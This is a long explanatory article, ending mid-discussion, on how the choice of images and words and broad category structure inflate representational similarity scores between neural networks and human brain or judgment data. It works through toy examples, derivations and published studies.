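# How the choice of images and words affects measured similarity between neural networks and people

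## What does a similarity score between a network and a person measure?

A similarity score between a neural network and a person measures how closely the two agree about which items are alike. A neural network is a program that uses rules learned from data to turn an image or a word into long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers present the same set of images or words, called the stimulus set, to both the network and the person. They work out which pairs of items each treats as similar and which as different, then measure how well the two patterns agree. Neuroscientists use these scores to test models of the brain, and psychologists use them to model human judgment. Some people who work on AI safety take high scores as a sign that networks form the same concepts as people.

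A similarity score depends on the set of stimuli used to compute it. If the set mixes animals with vehicles, a network can score high even if it agrees with people about little except which items are animals. The same network can score low on a set that contains only animals.

### Representational similarity analysis

Many of these comparisons use representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) introduced to get round a problem of correspondence. A layer of a network may have thousands of units and a brain scan thousands of measuring points, and nobody knows which unit should go with which point. RSA avoids the question by comparing distances between stimuli, which exist on both sides. It has four steps:

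1. Choose the stimuli.
2. Record a response to each one. For a network this is the list of activations in one layer; for a brain it is the activity at every measuring point in one region.
3. For every pair of stimuli, compute how far apart the two responses are, and enter the result in a table with one row and one column per stimulus. This table is the dissimilarity matrix (RDM).
4. Correlate the network's matrix with the human one.

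Researchers can choose among several distance measures in the third step. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, list the Euclidean distance, the correlation distance (1 minus the correlation between the two responses) and the Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for noise in the measurements. In the basic form of the matrix, the diagonal holds zeros and the two halves mirror each other, so *n* stimuli give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 separate entries. For example, four stimuli give 6 entries. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025), which used RSA to relate two kinds of brain recording to the layers of a network, had 24 objects, which give 276 entries.

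For the fourth step, write $a_{ij}$ for the network's dissimilarity between stimuli *i* and *j*, and $b_{ij}$ for the person's. The Pearson correlation between the two matrices over a stimulus set *S* is

$$r_S(A,B)=\frac{\sum (a_{ij}-\bar a)(b_{ij}-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum (a_{ij}-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum (b_{ij}-\bar b)^2}}$$

where each sum runs over all pairs of stimuli in *S*, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages over those pairs. The result is 1 when the entries of one matrix rise in a straight line with the entries of the other, −1 when they fall in a straight line, and 0 when there is no linear relation. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks: the smallest dissimilarity counts as 1, the next as 2, and so on. Nili and colleagues prefer ranks, since there is seldom reason to expect distances in a brain scan to grow in proportion to distances in a model.

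Comparing ranks can also mislead when a model assigns the same dissimilarity to many pairs, as a model that contains only category labels does. Nili and colleagues simulated brain data from a known "true" model, imitating human responses to a set of 92 images. With the Spearman correlation, two models built from category membership scored significantly higher than the true one. The true model scored highest with Kendall's τ<sub>A</sub>, a rank correlation that counts how often two entries are in the same order in both matrices.

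### The human side of the comparison

Three kinds of human data go into these scores. Brain recordings, from scanners or electrodes, yield a matrix in the way just described. Similarity ratings yield a matrix more directly. People rate the similarity of pairs of items on a scale, or arrange pictures on a screen so that similar ones are near each other. Nili and colleagues add that reaction times, or how often people confuse two objects, can serve the same purpose. The third kind of data comes from the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three items, called a triplet, and picks the one least like the other two.

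For odd-one-out data, researchers usually report a different score, the share of human choices that the network predicts. They compute the network's similarity for each of the three pairs, find the most similar pair, and take the remaining item as the predicted odd one. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) uses a probabilistic version of this rule, in which the probability of choosing item *k* is proportional to $\exp(s_{ij})$, where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of the other two items.

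Born and colleagues also show that how similar people find two images can depend on the images around them, so context can change the human data before anyone applies a similarity formula. Their data come from a task in which people saw one image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. The researchers split these answers into triplets, with the central image as context. Given a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, a model that ignores context picks the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. People who had a deer as the central image left out the canoe. A model that adjusts its similarities to the context image predicted human choices up to 15% better than one that does not.

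No model should be expected to score 1 against real human data, because people differ from one another and recordings of the same person vary from one run to the next. The noise ceiling is the best score that any model could reach given this variation. Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound for it. For the upper bound, they average the matrices of all subjects, after a suitable transformation, and correlate the average with each subject's own matrix. No other matrix can do better on those subjects, but the estimate is too high because the average contains each subject's noise. For the lower bound, they correlate each subject's matrix with the average of the other subjects' matrices. A network that scores below the ceiling fails to capture something that people share. If a network reaches a ceiling that is far below 1, the experiment is too noisy to reveal what else may be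 missing.

The ceiling comes from the same pairs of items as the score, so it also depends on the stimulus set. If people agree that cats are unlike buses, their agreement helps raise the ceiling on a set of cats and buses, even if they disagree about which cats resemble each other.

### An example with four items

Take a dog, a cat, a car and a bus, and suppose that a network gives these dissimilarities (all the numbers here are invented):

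| Network | dog | cat | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| **cat** | 1 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| **car** | 7 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| **bus** | 8 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

A person gives these:

| Person | dog | cat | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 0 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| **cat** | 3 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| **car** | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| **bus** | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

Both matrices separate animals from vehicles, with distances of 1 to 3 within a category and 7 to 9 across categories. Within each of these ranges, the two matrices rank the pairs in opposite orders. The closest pair is dog and cat for the network, but car and bus for the person. Among the pairs that cross categories, dog and car are the closest for the network and the farthest apart for the person, and the reverse is true of cat and bus.

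The average entry is 6 in both matrices. The network's entries for dog–cat, car–bus, dog–car, dog–bus, cat–car and cat–bus differ from that average by −5, −3, 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the person's differ by −3, −5, 3, 2, 2 and 1. The products of the two differences for each pair are 15, 15, 3, 4, 4 and 3, which add up to 44. The squared differences add up to 52 for each matrix. The Pearson correlation is therefore 44/52, or about 0.85.

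The 44 is the sum of two parts, 48 from the category averages and −4 from the differences between the entries and those averages. Replacing every within-category entry with the within-category average, 2, and every cross-category entry with the cross-category average, 8, makes the two matrices identical, and their products then add up to 48. The original entries differ from these averages by −1, 0 or +1, and the person's differences are exactly the network's with the signs reversed, so they contribute −4. The coarse contrast between categories therefore accounts for more than all of the agreement, and the rest of the two matrices disagrees perfectly. The Spearman correlation is still positive but lower, at 7/17 or about 0.41, because ranks shrink the large gap between 3 and 7 to a single step.

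Suppose we replace the vehicles with a wolf and a lion. Suppose also that the network groups the photographs by setting, with the pets indoors and the wild animals outdoors, while the person groups the animals by family, putting the dog with the wolf and the cat with the lion. The dog–cat entries do not change.

| Pair | Network | Person |
|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 1 | 3 |
| wolf–lion | 1 | 3 |
| dog–wolf | 3 | 1 |
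| cat–lion | 3 | 1 |
| dog–lion | 3 | 3 |
| cat–wolf | 3 | 3 |

The average is now 7/3. The products of the deviations from the average add up to −8/3, and the squared deviations add up to 16/3 in each column, so the correlation is −0.5. The Spearman correlation is also −0.5 because each column contains only two different values.

The score for the same network and the same person has gone from 0.85 to −0.5. The dog–cat pair, whose two entries are 1 and 3 in both calculations, shows how. Among the animals, 1 is below the average and 3 is above it, so the pair counts as a disagreement and adds −8/9 to the sum. Once the vehicles are included, both entries are far below an average of 6, and the pair adds +15. The formula compares each pair's entries with the averages for the whole set, so adding or removing items changes what every other pair contributes. The score is therefore defined only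 for two systems and a stimulus set together, which is why $r_S(A,B)$ has the subscript *S*.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes a related point about comparisons between networks. Researchers compare each trained model's output on some data, $f_\theta(X)$, and according to the paper, the models and their capacity alone are unlikely to explain why two such outputs agree.

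### Same geometry, different features

RSA compares geometry, the arrangement of the stimuli as points in a space. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) describes the distance matrix as an abstraction from the roles of individual neurons. This abstraction is the purpose of the method, but it also means that quite different sets of units can yield the same matrix. Rotating a cloud of points leaves every Euclidean distance unchanged, so a network with one unit for size and another for furriness can have exactly the same matrix as a network in which both units respond to a mixture of the two.

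Two systems can respond to different properties of the stimuli and still produce the same distances between them. If every animal in a stimulus set stands on grass and every vehicle on asphalt, a network that responds only to the ground will separate the images in the same way as a person who sorts them into animals and vehicles.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give a similar case from brain research. An experimenter looks for a brain response to the ripeness of apples, using a variety that tends to be red when ripe and is green when unripe. A response to colour will then look like a response to ripeness. The remedy is to use apples that can be green when ripe, so that the two properties vary independently. Pohl and colleagues hold that evidence for a representation should show that the response carries information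 about the feature, that it does not change with other features, and that later processing uses it. A correlation between two matrices does not test the last of these.

Two systems can also do the same thing and have different geometries. Suppose two networks must each say whether exactly one of two lights is on, a task called XOR. One network might have a unit that responds when only the left light is on and another that responds when only the right one is. The other network might have a unit for "both on" and a unit for "both off", and answer yes when neither responds. Both networks are always right. In the first, "both on" and "both off" produce identical activations, and the two cases with a single light lie far apart. The second network has the reverse arrangement, so the two networks' matrices of squared distances correlate at exactly −1. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes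 feature representations?*, use XOR to make this point, and found it puzzling that trained networks which compute XOR show any positive similarity at all.

Later work found the same separation in trained networks and in theory. Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained many small networks to output two features of varying difficulty and compared the networks by RSA. Two networks that both computed a parity rule (whether a count is odd or even) on two sets of inputs scored as less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple linear features. The easier features accounted for more of the variation in the activations, and RSA with Euclidean distances is sensitive to variation. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies networks simple enough to analyse exactly.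 Their internal weights can drift while the function they compute stays the same, and for some types of solution the RSA correlation fluctuates unpredictably as the weights drift. The correlation reliably reflects function only where further constraints leave a single possible similarity matrix.

These networks are small or simplified, so they do not show how often large networks behave this way. But they show that a similarity score does not directly measure whether two systems perform the same computation.

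### From scores to shared concepts

Much of the interest in these scores outside neuroscience comes from the possibility that networks learn human concepts. Networks learn from photographs that people took and sentences that people wrote, so a network that predicts such material well may have formed the concepts people used to produce it. If it has, items that people group under one concept should lie close together in the network, and the similarity score should be high. People who accept this argument hope that engineers who want an AI system to act on human wishes can refer to concepts already inside it instead of defining them from scratch.

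A high score supports this conclusion only to the extent that a network without the concepts would have scored lower on the same stimuli. In the four-item example, a network without them could score higher. If it only separated animals from vehicles, assigning 2 to every pair within a category and 8 to every pair across categories, it would correlate with the person at 0.96, compared with 0.85 for the network that makes finer distinctions.

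Two hypotheses give reasons to expect networks and people to share concepts, even before anyone measures a score. The alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the first in *Alignment By Default* (2020), an essay on whether AI systems might come to pursue human values without any special technique. He argues that most of the detail in a physical system has no bearing on anything far away. The exact positions of the molecules in a tree, for example, make no predictable difference at a distance, because noise in the air between the tree and an observer wipes out the signal. Only a much smaller summary survives, and "tree" is a name for it. A system with limited capacity needs such summaries to predict the world, so many kinds of system should learn the same ones. Wentworth cites networks in which a single neuron, or a single direction among the activations, responds to trees. He gave about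 a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would contain human values in some similarly simple form, and about a 10% chance that the whole route to an aligned system would work in the short term. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) stated the general claim that most of the high-level concepts people use are "natural" in this sense, and that a wide range of architectures will reliably learn similar ones.

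In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks with different designs, training data and aims are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". In their analogy to Plato's cave, images and text are shadows of the same world, and networks trained on either recover more and more of that world. They give three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are better able to find the best solution, and deep networks favour simple solutions. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks were also more alike. Language models that were better at predicting text also had representations more similar to those of vision models when the researchers compared the two on Wikipedia images and their captions. They expect brains to converge on the same model, because brains also have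 to extract structure from images, text and sounds.

Researchers have connected both hypotheses to similarity between networks and people. In the discussion under *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, one reader proposed comparing the geometry of a person's brain activity for various concepts with the geometry of an AI system's activations. He wrote that being able to map one onto the other would probably establish that the person and the AI system have highly similar systems of concepts. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the platonic hypothesis to predict that larger, more broadly trained and multimodal models should match brain data better, if networks are approaching an ideal representation that brains share. The *Natural abstractions* entry in Shallow Review's overview of alignment research lists the platonic hypothesis among the work in its area and representational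 alignment as a related topic.

One reader of Wentworth's post pointed out that human languages, cultures and academic fields divide up the world differently, although human brains are nearly alike. This reader proposed separating the claim that natural abstractions are useful from the stronger claim that they are unique. Only the stronger claim would ensure that people and machines end up with the same concepts. Another reader found the hypothesis more plausible for "trees" than for "justice", which may depend on human social instincts and their evolutionary history. Wentworth replied that different minds may use different abstractions, but that the possible abstractions are not arbitrarily close to one another, so a rough indication is enough to pick one out. The hope about alignment depends heavily on whether this is true of evaluative concepts.

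Huh and colleagues acknowledge limits to their work. Their mathematical argument strictly holds only if each kind of observation preserves all the information about the world, which captions do not. They allow that researchers trying to imitate human performance may have pushed networks towards human-like representations, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. The agreement they measured between language and vision models rises with the quality of the language model but reaches only 0.16 on a scale whose maximum is 1, and they leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference. Their measure, like RSA, compares relations among a chosen set of data points. It counts how many of each point's nearest neighbours in one model are also its nearest neighbours in the other.

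*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of this type, which are based on covariance, cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs in response to horses and also to cows seen in bad light, knowing when it occurs does not settle whether it stands for horses and sometimes occurs by mistake, or stands for "horse or dimly lit cow". The paper concludes that the platonic hypothesis risks taking spurious correlation for representation, and suggests that a stronger version would have to examine how networks use their representations in tasks. In practice, the choice of stimuli affects how serious the problem is. If the stimulus set contains no dimly lit cows, a network whose state covers both horses and dimly lit cows will have the same dissimilarity matrix as one whose state covers only horses.

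## How much of a high score can a few broad categories produce?

The four-item example, which scored 0.85, was an extreme case because the finer distances ran in opposite orders. In real experiments, with dozens or thousands of stimuli, the finer distances are more likely to be unrelated than reversed. A short calculation gives the expected score for two systems that share only a division into categories.

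### The expected score

Let $C_{ij}$ be 1 if stimuli *i* and *j* belong to different categories and 0 if they belong to the same one. Suppose that the network's dissimilarity for each pair is $gC_{ij}+e_{ij}$ and the person's is $gC_{ij}+f_{ij}$, where *g* is the average dissimilarity across categories minus the average within them. The terms *e* and *f* represent everything else that affects the dissimilarities, and each has variance $s^2$. Suppose also that *e* and *f* are unrelated to each other and to the categories, so that within-category agreement is zero.

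Only $gC$ appears in both matrices, so their covariance is $g^2\operatorname{Var}(C)$. Each matrix has a total variance of $g^2\operatorname{Var}(C)+s^2$. Dividing the covariance by this variance gives an expected Pearson correlation of approximately

$$r=\frac{g^2\operatorname{Var}(C)}{g^2\operatorname{Var}(C)+s^2}$$

If a share *p* of the pairs crosses a category line, Var(*C*) is *p*(1 − *p*), which has a maximum of 0.25 when *p* is one half. Two groups of equal size come very close to this maximum. A gap of 2*s* then gives a correlation of 0.50, and a gap of 4*s* gives 0.80. With a gap of 2*s*, the within-category and cross-category pairs still overlap. If the noise is normally distributed, about 16% of the within-category pairs lie beyond the midpoint between the two averages.

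The expected correlations for large stimulus sets, with no within-category agreement at all, are:

| Stimulus set | *g* = *s* | *g* = 2*s* | *g* = 4*s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal groups | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Two groups, 70% and 30% | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Two groups, 90% and 10% | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Eight equal groups | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

A moderately uneven split barely weakens the effect, because 42% of the pairs still combine stimuli from different groups when the groups hold 70% and 30% of the stimuli. With a 90/10 split, only 18% of the pairs do, and Var(*C*) falls to about 0.15. Eight equal groups weaken the effect for the opposite reason. Seven in eight pairs combine stimuli from different groups, which leaves few within-category pairs to contrast with them.

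Rank correlations limit this effect. If two equal groups are so far apart that every within-category pair ranks below every cross-category pair in both matrices, and the order is otherwise random, the Pearson correlation approaches 1 as the gap grows. The Spearman correlation reaches only about 0.75, because a quarter of the variance in the ranks lies within the two halves of the ranking. Kendall's τ<sub>A</sub> reaches only about 0.5. Half of all comparisons between two entries are between a within-category pair and a cross-category pair, which both matrices always put in the same order. In the other half, agreements and disagreements cancel out.

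Real systems differ in how strongly they separate categories, and their finer distances may agree to some degree. Write $r_N$ for the correlation between the network's matrix and *C*, $r_P$ for the correlation between the person's matrix and *C*, and ρ for the correlation between what is left of the two matrices after subtracting the category averages. The score is then

$$r=r_N r_P+\rho\sqrt{(1-r_N^2)(1-r_P^2)}$$

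The first term comes from the categories and the second from finer agreement. In the four-item example, $r_N$ and $r_P$ are both 0.96 and ρ is −1, so the score is again 0.85. The factor that multiplies ρ shrinks as either matrix approaches a pure category matrix. A strong category contrast therefore raises the score and makes it less sensitive to finer agreement.

### A set that is half animate

Much of the early work used a single set of photographs, split almost exactly in half between animate and inanimate objects. The full set has 96 colour images on a grey background, 48 of faces and bodies of people and animals and 48 of natural and artificial things. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues used it in 2008 to compare human brain scans with recordings from monkeys. The monkey data covered only 92 of the images, and that smaller set became a standard.

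Those 92 images form 4,186 pairs. Whichever four images are missing, between 2,112 and 2,116 of the pairs (about 50.5%) combine an animate item with an inanimate one, so Var(*C*) is almost exactly 0.25. For a given gap and amount of noise, no other two-way split of the images could affect the score more.

In *Overfitting the Literature to One Set of Stimuli and Data*, Grootswagers and Robinson (2021) counted over 35 papers in computational cognitive neuroscience that used the set. Many of these papers also reused the same public brain recordings. Grootswagers and Robinson call the images a considerable advance over earlier ones and defend data sharing, but they worry that dozens of analyses of one set will produce findings that hold only for that set, especially since journals prefer positive results. They also point out odd category members, such as a picture of hair labelled as a human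 body, a cut-out wolf figurine labelled as animate, and scenes labelled as inanimate objects. The animate images also look more alike than the inanimate ones, so simple visual properties could explain part of the division between the two categories.

Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, collected human judgments for all 96 images. Sixteen people spent an hour arranging the pictures on a screen by similarity. The researchers compared the averaged result with scans of four people's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a region in which objects of the same category tend to produce similar activity. Both sides of this comparison are human, but the arithmetic is the same as for a network. These are the Spearman correlations, with the number of pairs behind each:

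| Pairs | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4,560 | 0.39 |
| Both animate | 1,128 | 0.34 |
| Both inanimate | 1,128 | 0.19 |
| One animate, one inanimate | 2,304 | −0.16 |

The whole set has a higher correlation than any of its parts, and the part containing just over half of the pairs has a negative correlation. The whole set's correlation is higher because pairs of one animate and one inanimate thing tend to have larger dissimilarities in both matrices.

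Mur and colleagues also fitted a model that contained only category divisions: animate/inanimate, face/body, human/non-human and natural/artificial. It accounted for 59% of the variance in the averaged judgments and 39% in the brain data. A network whose matrix matched the fitted model exactly would correlate with the averaged judgments at √0.59, or about 0.77, without any information about which tools or human faces resemble each other. Averaging helps produce this high correlation, because individual differences cancel out and the categories that people share remain. In individual people's matrices, after a small adjustment for noise, the categories accounted for only about 31% of the variance.

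The judgments and the brain data did agree within some categories, with a correlation of 0.60 among images of humans and 0.40 among faces. However, the images of humans include both faces and bodies, and the faces include both human and animal ones, so each of these subsets can itself be split into broad categories. Among the narrowest groups, Mur and colleagues found a significant correlation for human bodies but not for human faces, animal faces or animal bodies. After removing everything the category model explained, they found no significant correlation between the judgments and the brain data, although noise could have hidden a weak one.

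Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, used the same images to test 37 representations from computer models of vision. They measured how well each representation matched human IT cortex, using τ<sub>A</sub>, and how accurately a simple classifier could use it to separate animate from inanimate images. Across 35 of the representations, the two measures correlated at 0.75.

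Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte cautioned that this correlation might arise only because the categories form clusters in IT cortex, since any representation with the same clusters will also make classification easy. They repeated the comparison using only dissimilarities between two animate images or two inanimate images. The match with human IT still predicted accuracy, with a correlation of 0.45. The models that classified better therefore also resembled IT in ways that the animate/inanimate division does not explain, although each half of the set still contains large groups such as faces and bodies.

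The best of these models was AlexNet, a network trained on 1.2 million photographs labeled with 1,000 categories. Its best layer, with thousands of units, matched human IT at 0.24. The researchers then trained a classifier on other images to reduce that layer to one number per image, which separated animate from inanimate things. This number alone matched human IT at 0.25. In monkeys the full layer did better than the single number, at 0.29 against 0.20, so the rest of the layer did add to the match there. When the researchers added similar numbers for faces and for bodies and fitted the weight of each component, the match with human IT rose to 0.38. This was within the noise ceiling of 0.26 to 0.48, the range expected of a perfect model given the noise in the data.

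Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, later compared how well networks and explicit category models predict the human judgments. They asked one group of people to describe the 92 images and a second group to check the descriptions. This gave 120 visual features, such as "eye" or "red", and 114 categories, such as "animal" or "face". The researchers weighted the features, the categories and the units of two networks (AlexNet and the deeper VGG-16) to fit the judgments that Mur and colleagues had collected, and scored the predictions on images left out of the fitting. The last layer of each network explained most of the variance that any model could explain and did better than almost all the feature models, but no layer did as well as the category models.

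The category models had an advantage because their labels came from people, and they included narrow categories such as "great dane" as well as broad ones. Their success therefore does not show that broad categories are enough. An earlier analysis, *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, found that a category model almost fully explained the same judgments, with four main clusters: humans, other animals, natural objects and manmade objects.

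### Networks trained on a handful of classes

These studies examined networks that had learned 1,000 categories. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, asked what happens when a network learns only a few. They trained hundreds of networks and varied how finely the labels divided the training images. The images came from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.26 million photographs in 1,000 categories. To make the coarse labels, they followed these steps:

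1. Pass every photograph through an existing network, such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. Each photograph becomes a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions.
2. Find the principal components of this cloud of points. The first is the direction along which the points vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on.
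3. Split the photographs at the median of the first component, which gives two classes. With CLIP, this component separates natural objects from manufactured ones.
4. Split them again at the median of the second component to get four classes, and continue up to six components and 64 classes.

Mehta and Bonner then trained networks from random weights to predict these labels. With eight classes made from CLIP, each class held about 94,000 to 221,000 photographs, and each label carried at most three bits of information. For comparison, they also trained networks of the same design on the same photographs with the original 1,000 labels.

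The study used RSA with Spearman correlations to compare the networks with three kinds of data: brain scans of eight people looking at natural scenes, recordings from two macaques looking at pictures of objects, and human similarity judgments, derived from millions of odd-one-out choices, for the 1,854 object concepts in the THINGS database. Each network's score came from its best layer, which was chosen on one part of the stimuli and scored on the rest.

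Eight classes were enough for a network to match or exceed the 1,000-class network in the higher visual areas of both species. On the human judgments, the coarse networks scored clearly higher than the 1,000-class network. Even networks trained on only two classes from CLIP did so, although they had learned little more than whether a photograph shows something natural or manufactured. The eight-class network also scored higher than every existing network in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, a large recent model that learned from images without labels. Mehta and Bonner did not test the gaps to these existing networks for statistical significance.

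The advantage also appeared in three more modern network designs. Coarse networks trained on 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the training images, still matched human judgments better than a 1,000-class network trained on all of them. Labels based on other source networks gave similar results, except that two or four classes taken from DINOv3 did not significantly improve the match with human judgments.

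How the images were divided into classes mattered, however. When Mehta and Bonner based the classes on principal components of raw pixels, which reflected properties such as brightness and contrast, the trained networks matched the higher visual areas less well than an untrained network did. They also made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained on these classes did as well as the 1,000-class network on the human brain data and better on the judgments, though slightly worse than the network trained on CLIP's eight classes. They also trained networks on broader groupings of the ImageNet categories, taken from the upper levels of WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns. These networks did better than the 1,000-class network on the judgments only with ten or more classes.

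### Human-like vision or a coarse benchmark?

Mehta and Bonner conclude that human-like visual representations can emerge from very simple learning objectives. Another explanation is that scores on the THINGS judgments depend mostly on broad structure, so a network trained on little else outscores other networks.

The formula for the combined score shows how this could happen. Take a set with two equal groups, and a matrix of human judgments in which the category contrast accounts for 59% of the variance, the share that several divisions together reached in the data of Mur and colleagues. Then $r_P$ is 0.77. Suppose one network separates the categories by a small gap, *s*, but its finer distances correlate with the human ones at 0.5. Its score is 0.34 from the categories plus 0.29 from the finer distances, or 0.63. Suppose a second network has a gap of 4*s*, but its distances within categories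 have no correlation with the human ones. It scores 0.69, so it would rank above the first network.

Mehta and Bonner's account of the behavioural result fits this explanation. They attribute the coarse networks' better match with people to the way the concepts cluster. When they plotted the 1,854 concepts, animals, food and vehicles formed distinct clusters in both the human data and the coarse networks, while the concepts were more spread out in the 1,000-class network. It also seems unlikely that a network trained to tell natural from manufactured things would resemble human perception in detail more closely than one that has learned to tell 1,000 categories apart.

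Measuring agreement within categories would separate the two explanations. If coarse training makes a network's similarities more like people's, the eight-class network should also match people better when only animals are compared with each other, or only tools. If it only strengthens the broad contrasts, the advantage should shrink or disappear in those comparisons. Mehta and Bonner report that the eight-class network did better than the 1,000-class network in all ten groups they examined and for 82% of individual concepts. But they computed each concept's score from its whole row of the matrix, which holds its dissimilarity to every other concept in the database. For a living thing, only 204 of the 1,853 entries are comparisons with other living things, and the other 89% are comparisons with concepts outside the category. For an item of clothing or a body part, 92% are outside the category.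 A network that groups all the animals together, far from everything else, can do well on the row for "gorilla" even if it does not match people's judgments of which animals a gorilla resembles. The analysis shows that the gain is spread across many categories, but it does not separately measure agreement within them.

Several findings support the view that coarse training has a real effect on what networks learn. The coarse networks did well on recordings from monkeys and human brain responses to natural scenes, as well as on judgments about objects. To check whether a coarse network is just a simplified copy of the 1,000-class one, Mehta and Bonner reduced both networks to their leading principal components and compared them with the human data again. With three or more components, the coarse network was still closer to the human data.

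This control shows that a coarse network is not just a simplified copy of the 1,000-class network, but the two could still have much the same features, with the broad distinctions weighted more heavily in the coarse network. The control does not test this possibility, because keeping a few components of a representation does not enlarge the ones that separate the categories. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) did enlarge them in a network already trained on 1,000 categories, which raised its match from 0.24 to 0.38. Mehta and Bonner's brain data are also consistent with a difference in weights. When a regression could reweight each network's features to predict activity in the higher visual areas, the coarse networks came close to the 1,000-class network with eight classes and matched it with 32. Such reweighting would reduce the effect of a difference in weights between the two kinds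 of network.

The brain results therefore support the moderate claim that a few well-chosen distinctions can teach a network features about as useful for predicting visual cortex as those it learns from 1,000 categories. The higher scores than CLIP and DINOv3 on human judgments are weaker evidence of human-like perception, because stronger broad clusters would be enough to produce them. Mehta and Bonner accept that people must learn more than a handful of broad distinctions to recognise things in detail. The coarse labels are also simple, at three bits each, but they came from the principal components of CLIP, which had first learned from a very large collection of images and text.

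The broad categories may still be a real part of how people judge similarity. Mur and colleagues asked people to arrange objects by similarity, without mentioning categories, yet 15 of the 16 reported sorting them by kind. Monkey IT cortex shows the same main divisions between animate and inanimate things and between faces and bodies. Mehta and Bonner also cite evidence that the visual cortex of two-month-old infants already distinguishes several high-level categories. If a few large groups do dominate human similarity judgments, a measure that ignored them would misrepresent those judgments, and a network that reproduces them has captured part of how people make them.

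In Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's tests, models that lacked extensive training on labelled images did not reproduce the animate/inanimate division of IT cortex, even when their features were combined. Training on classes made from raw pixels did not help either. A high score on a mixed stimulus set can therefore be good evidence that a network has this broad division, provided that simple visual differences between the groups do not explain the score, but it is poor evidence about how the network represents the many concepts within each group.

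People's judgments and their visual cortex weight even the broad divisions differently, so networks have no single human pattern to match. Mur and colleagues found that people's judgments emphasized the divisions between humans and other animals and between natural and artificial objects more than IT cortex did. AlexNet's best layer also gave more weight than IT cortex to the divisions between human and animal faces and between natural and artificial objects, but less to the division between animate and inanimate. A network can therefore move closer to people's judgments and further from their visual cortex just by changing how strongly it separates a few large groups.

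## Are the categories confounded with simple image properties?

The calculations above used categories only to divide the stimuli, so any visual property that divides them the same way gives the same numbers. Such a property is a confound, meaning that it varies with the property of interest, so either could explain the result. For example, having a face is a confound if every animal in a set has a face and no object does.

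A confound can raise the score even when it matches the category imperfectly. Suppose that a person's dissimilarities depend only on whether two images belong to the same category, and a network's depend only on whether they share some visual property. Suppose also that there are two categories of equal size, that half of the images have the property, and that the property matches the category for a share *q* of the images. Over a large set of images, the two dissimilarity matrices correlate at $(2q-1)^2$. The correlation is 0 when *q* is 0.5, 0.36 when it is 0.8, and 0.64 when it is 0.9.

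### How appearance varies with category

Brightness, contrast, edge orientation and spatial frequency (how finely light and dark alternate across an image) are low-level properties. Texture, curvature and rough form usually count as mid-level. Both kinds vary with category. For example, most tools are elongated, buildings and other manufactured things have many right angles, and animals tend to have limbs and curved outlines.

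Some brain regions respond to simple image properties even when people do not recognise an object. *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex* (Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen, 2016) describes two examples from earlier work. A region known for responding to faces also responds more to an oval with most of its black elements in the top half than to one with most of them in the bottom half, although people see neither as a face. A region that responds most strongly to places also responds to objects made up of right angles.

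The 92 photographs that many studies reused have this confound. The animate images look more alike than the inanimate ones, which Grootswagers and Robinson attribute to the faces in many of the animate images. They note that the brain's division between animate and inanimate things is less prominent in experiments that controlled for systematic visual differences.

### Image statistics and brain activity

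Rice, Watson and colleagues (2014), in *Low-Level Image Properties of Visual Objects Predict Patterns of Neural Response*, measured how well low-level image properties predict the brain's response to categories. They scanned 20 people as they looked at images of bottles, chairs, faces, houses and shoes, and calculated how similar the patterns of brain activity were for each combination of categories. They then calculated the same similarities for the images themselves using GIST, a method that filters each image at eight orientations and four spatial frequencies and records the results in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid, giving 512 numbers. These numbers describe the edges and patterns in each part of the image, but not what the object is.

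Similarity in GIST and similarity in brain activity correlated at 0.79 across the ventral visual pathway, the chain of regions that includes IT cortex. Part of this correlation arises because images from the same category are similar in both GIST and brain activity. When Rice and colleagues left out the within-category comparisons, the correlation was still 0.53, so image statistics also predicted which pairs of categories produced similar activity. However, five categories form only ten pairs, and categories that look alike may also be alike in other ways.

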